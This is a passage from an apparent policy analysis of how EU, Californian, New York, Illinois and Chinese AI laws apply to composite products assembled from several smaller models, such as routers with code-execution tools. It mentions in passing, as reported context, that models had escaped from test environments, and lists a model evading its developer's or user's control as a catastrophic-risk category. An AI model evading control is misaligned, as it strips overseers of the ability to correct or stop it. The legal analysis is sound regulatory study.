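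Excluding high-risk uses would do little about the dangers that the systemic-risk rules are meant to address. The list of high-risk uses covers purposes such as hiring, credit and policing. A product's ability to help an attacker break into a hospital's computers isn't enough to put it on that list. The general assistant's provider also doesn't have to test for such an ability just because the product combines several capable models.

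If something did go wrong, the reporting duties would also be limited. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), a paper for the think tank CERRE, finds that providers of general-purpose models without systemic risk have no duty under the Act to monitor their models after release or to share information about serious incidents with downstream firms. General market surveillance rules would still require the firm, as the system's provider, to report suspected risks and cooperate with investigations. But the paper identifies a possible gap when the system isn't high-risk and its models have no systemic risk, which could be true of the test case.

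#### Who supervises the product

Article 75 simplifies supervision for companies that supply both the model and the system. If both come from the same corporate group, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the model rules, has exclusive power over the system, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports. Exceptions include certain high-risk systems and uses in law enforcement and finance. The arrangement has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

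This arrangement suits a product such as GPT-5, which uses OpenAI's own router and models. But in the test case, other companies supply the general models. The AI Office would supervise those companies, while a national authority would normally supervise the firm. Supervision would therefore be more divided for a product assembled from several companies' models than for an equally capable product from one company, and neither authority would automatically see how all the parts work together.

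### Variant B

In variant B, the law presumes that the paid closed model has systemic risk. The developer's duties continue when the firm connects the model to the router, the other models and the code-execution tool.

The firm doesn't become a model provider by paying for access, and it would be unlikely to become one by fine-tuning the model. A third of 10^26 FLOP is 3.3 × 10^25, which would cost about $23 million at Heim and Koessler's prices, more than the firm's annual revenue. The European Commission also notes that when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service, control of the weights may help decide which of them made the modification.

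Under the guidelines, however, the firm should count as the model's provider if it gets access to the model outside the EU, from a developer that has clearly ruled out any distribution or use in the EU, and then sells its product in the EU anyway. A firm with revenue of $20 million would then have the systemic-risk duties for a model whose weights it can't inspect.

The law ordinarily covers variant B better than the original test case, because someone has a duty to test variant B's most powerful component. But the closed model's developer can't foresee every product that will include the model, and its tests of the model alone might well miss a risk that arises only from the combination. For example, the closed model might plan a task without producing anything harmful, and one of the smaller models might then carry out the harmful step.

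*The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) says it is unclear how much a model developer must do about "foreseeable" uses of its model in agents. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the model rules, recognises that agents can together create risks even when no single output is harmful. According to Gardhouse and Oueslati, the Code gives no guidance on how to reduce those risks or on whether model developers are responsible for them.

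### Whether the Act is ready for agents

The European Commission takes the view that the AI Act already covers agents. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, calls the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model "sufficient". Agents have no category of their own, so the rules for both systems and models apply to them. The answer adds that the ban on harmful manipulation may require safeguards in an agent's design, and that providers of models with systemic risk must consider how their models behave in agents. It describes the Commission's views as "only preliminary".

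Nannini and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the definition of a system by checking it element by element. The definition allows for "varying levels of autonomy", adaptation after release and effects on physical or virtual surroundings, which all suit agents well. Nannini and colleagues are more worried about compliance. As of April 2026, they had found no AI Office guidance specifically on agents. They also conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider can't trace.

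Gardhouse and Oueslati, of the policy organisation The Future Society, accept that the Act applies in principle but argue that it works badly in practice, with problems in performance, misuse, privacy, equity and oversight. For example, the Act requires that people can stop a high-risk system, but stopping an agent doesn't reverse the payments it has already made. The Act's accuracy requirement depends on there being a correct answer to compare with, and open-ended work such as allocating housing assistance often has none.

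Their point that only model providers have to address misuse is the most important one for composites. Agent providers have general cybersecurity duties, but these are meant to protect the agent from attackers, and the worry with a capable composite is that its customers might use it to attack others. The firm that chooses the tools and connects the models has the most control over this, but the Act places the duty on the companies that trained the models. In the original test case, even those companies' models are below the systemic-risk threshold.

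In a related criticism, Meyers and colleagues argue that agents don't fit neatly into either the high-risk category or the general-purpose model category, because much of the risk depends on how someone deploys them. They recommend guidance on general-purpose AI systems and a review of the compute thresholds. Amazon and Microsoft, which both sell AI services, were among the project's supporters, but the criticism doesn't obviously favour them, since a rule based on more than training compute could bring more of their products into scope.

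The Commission has continued to defend the Act. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said in September that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The spokesperson was responding to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive to slow AI development, made after models had escaped from test environments. The Commission then pointed to the duty on providers of advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks. This answer is reasonable for the closed model in variant B, but it doesn't address a composite that contains no such model.

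The Commission is right on the narrow question of definitions. The Act covers an agent or a composite as a system with one or more models inside. The critics are right that a product can be covered by the Act without having suitable duties attached to it. For the original test case, premise 3 is therefore false if it means that no EU rules apply to the whole product, but true if it means that nobody has to test the whole product for dangerous capabilities merely because it is powerful, unless the Commission can use its power of designation to require such testing.

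### Whether the Commission could designate a composite

Article 51 applies to "a general-purpose AI model", in the text reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, and the procedure in Article 52 also refers to a model. On a plain reading, the Commission can designate a model inside the test case but not the test case as a whole.

The most obvious model for the Commission to designate would be the composite's largest general model. Annex XIII lets the Commission consider the tools a model has access to, and the Commission says that autonomy and tool use can be decisive. But the firm that built the composite supplied those tools. If the Commission designated the original model, the duties would fall on a developer that had published the weights and couldn't control the firm's copy. The developer could test the model again and publish warnings, but it couldn't redesign the composite.

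Designation wouldn't help if the main danger came from the code-analysis model, because that model isn't general-purpose. Slaughter and May make this criticism of the Act more generally, arguing that a narrow model for finding vulnerabilities in critical software could be highly risky and still be "completely outside" the systemic-risk rules.

The firm's fine-tuning offers a better route. The one-third figure is only an indicator, so the Commission could decide that the fine-tuning had significantly changed the model's capabilities even though it used 12.5% of the original compute. The firm would then be the provider of the fine-tuned model. The Commission could designate that model, taking its tools into account, and the systemic-risk duties would fall on the firm that built the composite. Both decisions would be open to challenge, and designation would need evidence that the model itself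 had capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. This route also wouldn't work against a firm that used other companies' models unchanged.

A bolder approach would be to treat the whole composite as a model. The Act doesn't define "AI model" separately from "general-purpose AI model", and the European Commission says it understands "model" in a broad sense. Some composites also look like models to their customers. Sakana AI presents its orchestrator Fugu as a multi-agent system that works "as a model", and charges for it by the token. If customers can build such a product into their own software as easily as a single model, it makes some sense to give its provider the same duties as a model provider.

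The arguments against this reading are stronger. The Commission's broad sense of "model" covers the stages of one model's development, starting with its large initial training run, but each general model in the test case had its own run. The product also fits an existing category in the Act, the general-purpose AI system, and lawmakers chose not to attach systemic-risk duties to that category. A court would probably be reluctant to let the Commission impose those duties by calling a system a model, when breaching them can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Only the Court of Justice of the EU could settle the question.

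Even if the Commission won that argument, it would have to show that the composite was as capable as the most advanced models of the time, a standard it expects to rise as models improve. A composite that matched only older models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would probably not meet that standard, although the providers of some of those models might still have systemic-risk duties.

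## Derived and combined models in California, New York and Illinois law

The EU has some rules for whole products, but the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois have none. These laws impose duties on whoever trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, so they don't cover a firm that only combines other companies' models. Two earlier texts, California's SB 1047 and the first version of New York's law, covered combinations more fully.

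### SB 1047's derivatives

The California Legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), to give the bill its full name, was mainly about "covered models", meaning AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. But the developer of a covered model also had duties for its "derivatives", of which there were four kinds:

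- an unmodified copy of the covered model
- a copy modified after training in some way other than fine-tuning
- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations
- a copy "combined with other software"

A covered model inside a scaffold or behind a router would have been a derivative of the last kind. Before training the model, its developer would have had to plan tests of whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer would also have had to explain how the tests addressed "post-training modifications", which included giving the model tools or data and building it into other software.

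The duty stayed with the company that trained the covered model. Anyone else became a developer only by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. A firm that merely assembled a product had no duties as a developer.

Under SB 1047, every derivative also had to start from a copy of a covered model. The original test case contains no covered model, so the bill would not have applied to it either. It would probably have applied to Variant B, although the firm never holds a copy of the closed model and only sends requests to the developer's copy.

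The bill had a gap, probably unintended, for cheap fine-tuning. Its third category required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million, and its second left out fine-tuning. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $1 million wasn't a derivative unless it had also been combined with other software.

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047, the earlier bill. Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, when "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Both objections would support a law based on more than the size of individual models.

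### The definitions in SB 53

The law that California adopted a year later, SB 53, is narrower on exactly this point. Its main definitions, in the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, are as follows:

- **Foundation model:** an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks.
- **Frontier model:** a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes "the original training run", later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".
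- **Frontier developer:** a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", and who "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the threshold requires.
- **Large frontier developer:** a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.
- **Deploy:** to offer a frontier model to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", except mainly to develop or evaluate it.

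The signed law drops the category of derivatives. A narrow model can't be a frontier model, however much compute went into it, because it isn't a foundation model. The governor had warned about small, specialised models, but the law he signed doesn't cover small models or specialised ones.

The Assembly committee's analysis explains much of this as a response to opposition. It calls SB 53 a "very light-touch" bill and lists the concessions lawmakers had made since the committee last approved it. They removed foundation models below the compute threshold, dropped independent audits, and raised the revenue figure from $100 million to $500 million. The Legislature's findings also cite the aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

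A frontier developer must publish a transparency report whenever it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report includes details such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. The developer must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A large frontier developer must also follow the framework it publishes, and publish summaries of its risk assessments.

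### What New York removed

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, on condition that lawmakers would amend it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) contains that version, which defined two kinds of frontier model. The first was a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The second was a model distilled from the first kind, if its own compute cost more than $5 million.

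At Heim and Koessler's prices, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations. The law specified average cloud prices, so the actual figure would have been different, but it was clearly far below 10^26. The largest model in the test case took 8 × 10^24 operations, or about $5.6 million at the same prices. If its developer had distilled it from a frontier model, it could have counted as a frontier model itself.

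The distillation clause had limited reach because the duties applied only to a "large developer" that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A start-up that distilled someone else's frontier model for $6 million would have produced a frontier model but had no duties for it. The clause would mostly have covered leading companies that sold smaller versions of their own models. It would still have been useful if a company kept its largest model private and sold only the distilled one.

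The first version also required a large developer's safety protocol to describe how the developer tested whether a frontier model could "be combined with other software", or run with more computational resources, in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. To comply, a developer would have had to consider scaffolds, orchestrators and heavy use of inference compute. The law also prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

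Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that this version copies California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word and drops the distillation clause, the cost threshold and the ban on risky deployment. The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) has no specific duty to test combinations either.

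Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It uses the same definition of a frontier model. Large frontier developers must publish their frameworks and hire independent auditors from 2028. The auditors check whether a developer has complied with the law's section on frameworks and transparency, so they would examine combinations only to the extent that section covers them.

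| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | RAISE Act of December 2025 | SB 53, amended RAISE Act and SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any AI model above the threshold | Any AI model above the threshold | Foundation models above the threshold |
| Main threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million | 10^26 operations and $100 million | 10^26 operations |
| Distilled models | No special rule | Covered if compute cost over $5 million | No special rule |
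| Testing for combination with other software | Required | Required | Not specifically required |
| Release despite unreasonable risk | Banned | Banned | No explicit ban |

### The original test case

None of the three laws applies to the original test case, whose parts together took only 19% of the threshold compute. Its code-analysis model isn't a foundation model, whoever trained it. The firm is therefore not a frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

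The question is harder for a bigger composite, such as a product containing 12 general models of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, or 1.08 × 10^26 in total. California and New York define an "artificial intelligence model" as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. This is close to the EU's definition of an AI system, and SB 1047 had used nearly the same words to define artificial intelligence in general. Someone could argue that the whole product fits the state definition and is therefore a single model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

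The argument is probably wrong. It would make a company that trained all 12 models a frontier developer, because the company would also have used that much compute itself. But the rule for counting compute refers to "the original training run", in the singular, and to changes to "a preceding foundation model", and neither phrase fits 12 separately trained models very well. Illinois doesn't define an AI model, so the argument has even less support there.

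Even if it succeeded, it wouldn't help with a firm that bought or downloaded the 12 models. The firm wouldn't have trained them, and the California and New York definitions also require the firm to have used the compute.

The counting rule is unclear about merged models and doesn't address distillation. If a developer merges the weights of two models, one of them could count as the "preceding foundation model" and the merger as a material modification. The merger itself uses very little compute, and the text doesn't settle whether the second model's original training counts. The European Commission's guidelines do count it. For a distilled model, none of the three laws has a rule that adds the teacher's compute, whereas the Commission counts the compute the teacher uses to generate private training data.

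Incident reporting has the same limits. If a customer used the test case in an attack that caused $2 billion of damage, the attack wouldn't be a critical safety incident under any of the three laws, because every kind of incident they define involves a frontier model. California and Illinois encourage reports about less heavily trained foundation models, but only from frontier developers.

California's whistleblower rules are a partial exception, because they protect certain employees who report catastrophic risks from a frontier developer's foundation models, including those below the compute threshold. If a frontier developer built a composite from its own smaller models, an employee responsible for assessing such risks could report a danger from it under these rules. The firm in the test case isn't a frontier developer, so these rules don't protect its employees.

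### Variant B

In variant B, all three laws cover the closed model's developer. The developer "deploys" the model when it sells the firm access, because the definition includes making a model available for combination with other software. It must publish a transparency report by the time it first deploys the model, but it doesn't have to publish another each time a customer connects the model to something new.

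The firm has no duties under these laws because it hasn't trained a frontier model. Higher revenue wouldn't change this, since the revenue test applies only to frontier developers. A bank with $50 billion in revenue could assemble variant B and still not be a large frontier developer.

New York and Illinois both require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement about their ownership and contacts. Both set a penalty of $1,000 a day for "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without one. The penalty almost certainly doesn't apply to the firm, because it covers only failures to file a required disclosure, and only large frontier developers have to file. The firm arguably operates a large frontier model when it runs its product, though neither law defines the term.

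#### Harm from a combination

The developer's duties can still cover some of the danger from variant B. All three laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's actions, including deployment, will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

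- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or certain acts that would be crimes if a human did them, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Because deployment includes offering a model for combination, a foreseeable disaster involving a customer's composite can be a catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer's framework should therefore address it, but the developer largely decides how thoroughly. The Assembly committee points out that SB 53 sets no specific standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and reduce the risks.

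The laws exclude harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". SB 1047 had a similar exclusion, but it explicitly counted "other models" as other software, and it depended on whether the covered model had contributed to the other software's ability to cause harm. The current laws don't mention other models, but a court would very likely treat a model as software anyway.

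Suppose a customer uses variant B to attack a power company. If the closed model finds the flaw, writes the attack and runs it through the code-execution tool, it has clearly contributed. The exclusion applies if a smaller model does all of that and the closed model only edits the final summary.

The difficult cases are in between. For example, the closed model might write a general plan for testing a network, which the smaller models then turn into an attack. The plan may well be a material contribution, but the laws do not define "materially contribute". The frontier model must also be carrying out the attack itself, and here the smaller models do that. The developer could argue that its model only gave advice. The laws list expert-level advice on weapons as a danger, but not expert-level advice on cyberattacks.

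New York's amended RAISE Act also preserves a large frontier developer's right to argue that another person or factor is responsible for a harm. In variant B, the obvious candidate is the firm that chose the tools and connected the models, although the Act imposes no duties on that firm.

### Fine-tuning an open frontier model

The three laws are hardest to apply when a firm builds on another company's model. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and a small firm fine-tunes it with 10^24 operations and sells the result. Whether the small firm becomes a frontier developer depends on whether the compute used to train the original model counts toward the firm's total.

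On a cumulative reading, all the training behind the modified model counts, whoever paid for it. The total is 1.21 × 10^26 operations, so the modified model is a frontier model. Because fine-tuning is a form of training, the firm has trained a frontier model and is therefore a frontier developer.

On an own-compute reading, the firm counts only the compute it used itself. This is 10^24 operations, or 1% of the threshold, so the firm has no duties.

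The fine-tuning rule somewhat supports the cumulative reading because it includes "the original training run" without requiring that the same developer carried it out, and "a preceding foundation model" could be anyone's. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the count as cumulative. Cooley warns that later modifications could push a model over the threshold even if the original training didn't, and advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the law covers them. Neither source settles whether one firm must count another's training.

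The own-compute reading is stronger in California and New York, mainly because their definitions of a frontier developer require that the person "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. It is hard to argue that a small firm used 1.2 × 10^26 operations by downloading the resulting model. The Assembly committee's analysis also describes a frontier developer as someone with access to the necessary level of compute, which this firm doesn't have.

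The cumulative reading would also make the law surprisingly broad. Anyone who fine-tuned an open frontier model, even a student working at home, could become a frontier developer, because the definition sets no minimum for how much they must add. SB 1047 had set that minimum at 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. Lawmakers wanted a lighter law and said they wanted to spare smaller companies, so it seems unlikely that they meant to reduce that minimum to almost nothing.

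It is less clear whether the small firm is a frontier developer in Illinois, which defines the term as a person who "trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model" using compute that meets the threshold. The definition omits the words about what the person "has used". If the original training run counts toward the modified model's total, the small firm arguably fits this definition. But "using" could still refer to compute that the firm itself supplies. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the threshold definitions in the three states materially identical, which suggests that the omission may not have been meant to widen the law.

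The two readings can also be partly combined. In California and New York, the modified model could be a frontier model because of its total compute, while the small firm isn't a frontier developer because it used too little compute itself. Nobody would then have to publish a transparency report for the modified version, because the original developer didn't make or deploy it. The original developer would still have duties for the model it released.

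A similar gap exists near the threshold. If training the open model had taken 9.95 × 10^25 operations, its developer would have been just below the threshold, and the small firm's fine-tuning would have brought the total to 1.005 × 10^26. Under the own-compute reading, neither company would be a frontier developer, even though the finished model had passed the threshold.

The EU's one-third rule gives a much clearer answer in the main example. The firm would probably not become the model's provider, because a third of 1.2 × 10^26 is 4 × 10^25, and the firm used one-fortieth of that.

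#### Why the answer matters more for large firms

Even the cumulative reading would have modest effects on a firm with $20 million in revenue. The firm would have to publish the short transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In California and Illinois, it would also have to follow the whistleblower rules. These basic duties have no minimum revenue, so Future of Privacy Forum's chart goes too far when it describes neither New York's law nor California's as applying to small developers.

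In all three states, only large frontier developers face civil penalties for breaking the transparency and reporting rules. In California the penalties are up to $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois they are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A small frontier developer that never published its report would be breaking the law, but the state's attorney general couldn't seek these penalties from it.

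A company with $2 billion in revenue would have much more at stake if it fine-tuned the same open model. The cumulative reading would make it a large frontier developer, which would need a full framework in all three states and, from 2028, an annual audit in Illinois. A court is therefore more likely to settle the question in a case against a large company than a small one, unless a whistleblower at a small firm sues first.

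The revenue test uses the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue grew from $100 million to $2 billion in one year wouldn't have the heavier duties until the next.

### Who can change the definitions

SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute threshold by regulation, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. Earlier drafts of SB 53 gave the attorney general a similar power over which developers the law covered. Lawmakers replaced that power with a requirement that California's Department of Technology review the definitions every year and advise the Legislature. The first report is due by 1 January 2027.

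The department can recommend changes to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". According to the Assembly committee, the department may propose criteria based on capability as well as numerical criteria such as compute and revenue. It could therefore recommend measuring what a model can do with tools.

But the law's instructions for the review don't favour a rule for composites. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, whether outsiders can verify this, and how simple the definitions are. A compute threshold for single models does well on all three, but a test of a finished composite would do badly on the first, because the composite's capabilities depend on how someone puts the parts together. The review is also meant to keep the law focused on frontier foundation models, which a composite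 of smaller models doesn't contain.

New York's regulator has more power because a new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the RAISE Act and consider further reporting or publication requirements. The office could probably clarify whose compute counts when a firm fine-tunes another company's model. It might also require large frontier developers to report what they know about risky products built on their models, which would help with variant B.

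The office probably couldn't extend the law to the original test case, because its power to implement duties on frontier developers doesn't obviously include a power to create duties for firms that have never trained a frontier model. It could ask the legislature for that power in the annual report it must publish from 2028, which can recommend changes to the law.

### Federal preemption

Federal law can preempt, or override, state law, and SB 53 expressly gives way to the extent that it does. In March 2026, Cooley reported that the White House was urging Congress to preempt state AI laws, but that California's and New York's would remain in force until Congress or the courts acted. In July, Crowell & Moring described the three states' laws as essentially a national framework, even without federal action. Latham & Watkins noted that President Trump had signed an executive order in June creating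 a review process for new frontier models. Because that process is voluntary, it gives little obvious ground for preempting mandatory state rules.

The states have also prepared for federal rules that don't preempt their own. California and New York can allow developers to report incidents under an equivalent federal scheme instead of the state one. Illinois can accept compliance with federal rules in place of compliance with its entire law, if those rules include equivalent independent audits.

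If Congress preempted the three laws without replacing them, the developer of the closed model in variant B would no longer have duties under state law. Nothing would change in the original test case, where the laws impose no duties. But a broadly worded federal law could also prevent the states from later adding a rule for composites.

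## Services as the regulated object in China

China's main regulation on chatbots and similar products, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), applies to anyone who uses generative AI to offer a service to the public in mainland China. It has no compute threshold, so a firm that builds such a service from other companies' small models has its own duties under the regulation, unless it provides the product only to its own staff.

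### Who has to comply

Article 22 defines a provider as an organisation or individual that uses generative AI technology to provide services, including through an API (an interface that lets other software send requests). The technology can be "models and relevant technologies" that generate text, images, audio or video. The definition does not depend on who trained the models or how many there are, so it covers a router that sends requests to three models as well as a single chatbot.

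Providers are responsible for what their services generate, as if they had produced it themselves. They must use data and foundation models from lawful sources, stop illegal content when they find it, and act against users who break the law. When regulators inspect a service, the provider must explain where the training data came from and how the algorithms work, which a firm that downloaded its models may not know.

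The Interim Measures don't define "the public". In the month the rules took effect, the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) reviewed the likely disputes. Consumer products clearly count as services to the public. Business products may count too, for example if a customer uses one to answer the public's questions. Trial versions aren't automatically exempt, especially if they have many testers. Han Kun also warned that a firm that wraps another company's AI product, or calls it through an API, may itself count as a provider, which would cover many composite systems.

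Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, and sets no limit on what they can build. At a factory in Nanjing, more than 80 AI agents belonging to the telecoms company ZTE jointly decide which box goes to which point on the production line, according to Xinhua's *AI agents clock in at Chinese farms, factories, firms* (2026). The plant's supply chain alone uses over 9 billion tokens a day. If the agents serve only ZTE, the Measures do not cover them, however capable they are together.

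Institutions have to keep track of this boundary as their projects grow. Peking University's form for AI projects, *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), asks whether a project's users are only its developers, one department, the whole university or the outside public. A team that fine-tuned an existing model must also say whether that model has a filing number.

### Filing and registration

Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing only for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*, by the lawyers 李 and 徐, quotes an older regulation that explains this phrase. The regulation covers forums, blogs, chat rooms, short video, live streaming and similar services, and any other service that gives the public a channel for opinions or can mobilise people to act.

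The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs the filing system with its provincial offices. A guide for local companies, the Guangzhou municipal government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes six steps:

1. The provider notifies the provincial office and gets a filing form.
2. It prepares the documents that the form and the assessment criteria call for.
3. It assesses its own product, writes up the results and sets up test accounts.
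4. It submits the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office reviews the documents and runs safety tests. If the product fails, the provider revises the documents or adjusts the model, and submits again.
6. The CAC does its own document and technical review. It then issues a filing number or makes the provider start again.

The documents include a security assessment report, a privacy policy, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The provider must supply test accounts both with and without its additional content filter. This is sensible for a composite system, because officials can see what the models produce without the filter. Providers file their algorithms separately, within ten working days of starting the service.

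A lighter procedure, called registration, applies to products that directly call a model that already has a filing. Local offices handle it, and the provider doesn't have to submit a security assessment report. CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), published on 20 November, gives the current totals. The earlier totals come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

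| | End of 2025 | 31 October 2026 | Added in September and October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services with a full filing | 748 | 1,245 | 133 |
| Registered applications or functions | 435 | 955 | 224 |

Registrations more than doubled in ten months, while filings grew by two-thirds. Any live product must prominently display the name of the model it uses and its filing or registration number.

Registration is a reasonable check on a chat interface to one tested model. It is a weaker check on a composite, because the security assessment covered the model's original service and the new product may give the model different tools. The CAC notice also doesn't limit how many filed models a product can call. A firm could apparently connect five of them to a code-execution tool and register the result without submitting an assessment of the combination.

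### Rules added in 2025 and 2026

Rules that took effect in September 2025 require AI-generated content to carry a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (钟, 2026), a newspaper article on AI legislation, reports that hidden labels helped one university team trace a fake news story in 12 hours, compared with an earlier average of 72. But plenty of AI content on video and social media still has no label. Metadata suits composite systems better than watermarks in the wording because a provider can add it to the finished file.

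The amended Cybersecurity Law has clauses on AI. In a 法治日报 interview, *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called them a solid legal basis for trustworthy and controllable AI. He also recommended moving filing and security assessment from departmental rules into higher-ranking law, so the clauses evidently didn't settle the legal status of filing.

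A draft revision of China's general regulation on internet services, published by the Cyberspace Administration of China in July 2026, would require a security assessment for information services that can influence opinion or mobilise people. It would also require approval from the telecoms authority before anyone offers an internet information service. A law professor quoted in 央视新闻's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026) said that such services now include agents.

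AI companions have had their own rules since July 2026, when measures on human-like interactive services took effect, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree. The CAC's latest batch of filings includes one such service. The same digest reports that the first stage of a campaign against abuses of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information. The authorities do act against finished products, though the amount of information removed suggests that content was a large part of their concern.

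Most of the new texts on agents are guidance or voluntary commitments. The government's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, from September 2026, covers the risks of agents, as China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) explains. In November, Tencent, Alibaba and other companies published a pact with eight commitments, including commitments to make agents more secure and better able to work with one another. Caijing's *中国信通院、腾讯、蚂蚁、阿里、抖音等共同起草发布智能体发展自律公约* (2026) describes the pact as industry self-discipline that carries out an earlier government policy on agents.

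The industry ministry's notice on phones, tablets and wearables with preinstalled agents is more concrete. According to 周 (2026), in *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理*, it calls for risk assessment and better testing before these devices can connect to telecoms networks. The checks cover the agent's permissions, how it carries out tasks, and data security. Before upgrading the agent over the air, a company must write a plan and have experts assess it. App developers are to state whether they allow agents to operate their apps.

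This notice addresses combination more directly than the filing rules do because it concerns how an agent and a device work together, including after an upgrade. Composites change often, since a builder can quickly swap one model for another. But the notice applies only to devices, so it wouldn't affect the test case, which customers use online.

### The test case in China

If the firm in the test case offers its product in mainland China, its obligations depend on who uses the product and for what purpose.

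| Version | Do the Interim Measures apply? | Probable procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Original, sold to the public as a general assistant | Yes | Full filing with a security assessment |
| Variant B, sold the same way, if all its general models have filings | Yes | Registration |
| Either version, sold to the public only for finding software flaws | Yes | Possibly neither |
| Either version, used only by the firm's own staff | No | Neither |

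The original version probably needs a full filing because the firm fine-tuned the largest model. Even if the model's developer had filed it, the firm would be running its own altered copy rather than calling the filed model directly. This isn't explicit in the rules, and a local office might accept registration instead if the fine-tuning was light.

Variant B contains a far more powerful model but could qualify for the lighter procedure, registration. There is some logic to this, since the closed model would already have been through a security assessment. But the firm wouldn't have to submit an assessment of what the model can do in combination with the other models and the code-execution tool. If the closed model had no filing in China, perhaps because its developer was foreign, the firm couldn't use registration. Under Article 20, the CAC can have other agencies block services from abroad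 that break the rules.

The most worrying case is a product sold only for finding software flaws. It generates text for the public, so the provider's general duties apply. But it gives nobody a channel for opinions and has no obvious way to mobilise people, so on a plain reading of Article 17 it needs no filing. Regulators may well read the article more broadly. If they don't, officials might never test the version of the test case that is most useful to an attacker.

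If only the firm's staff use the product, the Interim Measures don't apply. Laws on crime, data and privacy still do, but they don't require anyone to test the product on the basis of how powerful it is. The EU's rules on systems, by contrast, can cover a system that a firm builds for its own use if the purpose is sensitive enough.

The rules apply less clearly to products sold to other businesses. On Han Kun's reading, they would probably cover a product if the customer used it in its public help desk, but might not if the customer gave it only to its own engineers. Two copies of the same product could therefore have different legal positions.

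### What the checks look for

China has broader rules for composites that anyone can use than the EU or the three American states. Premise 3, that no other duty applies to the whole composite, is false in China for most public products, though close to true for private ones. Premise 1 doesn't describe China's rules, because their heaviest duties don't depend on training compute.

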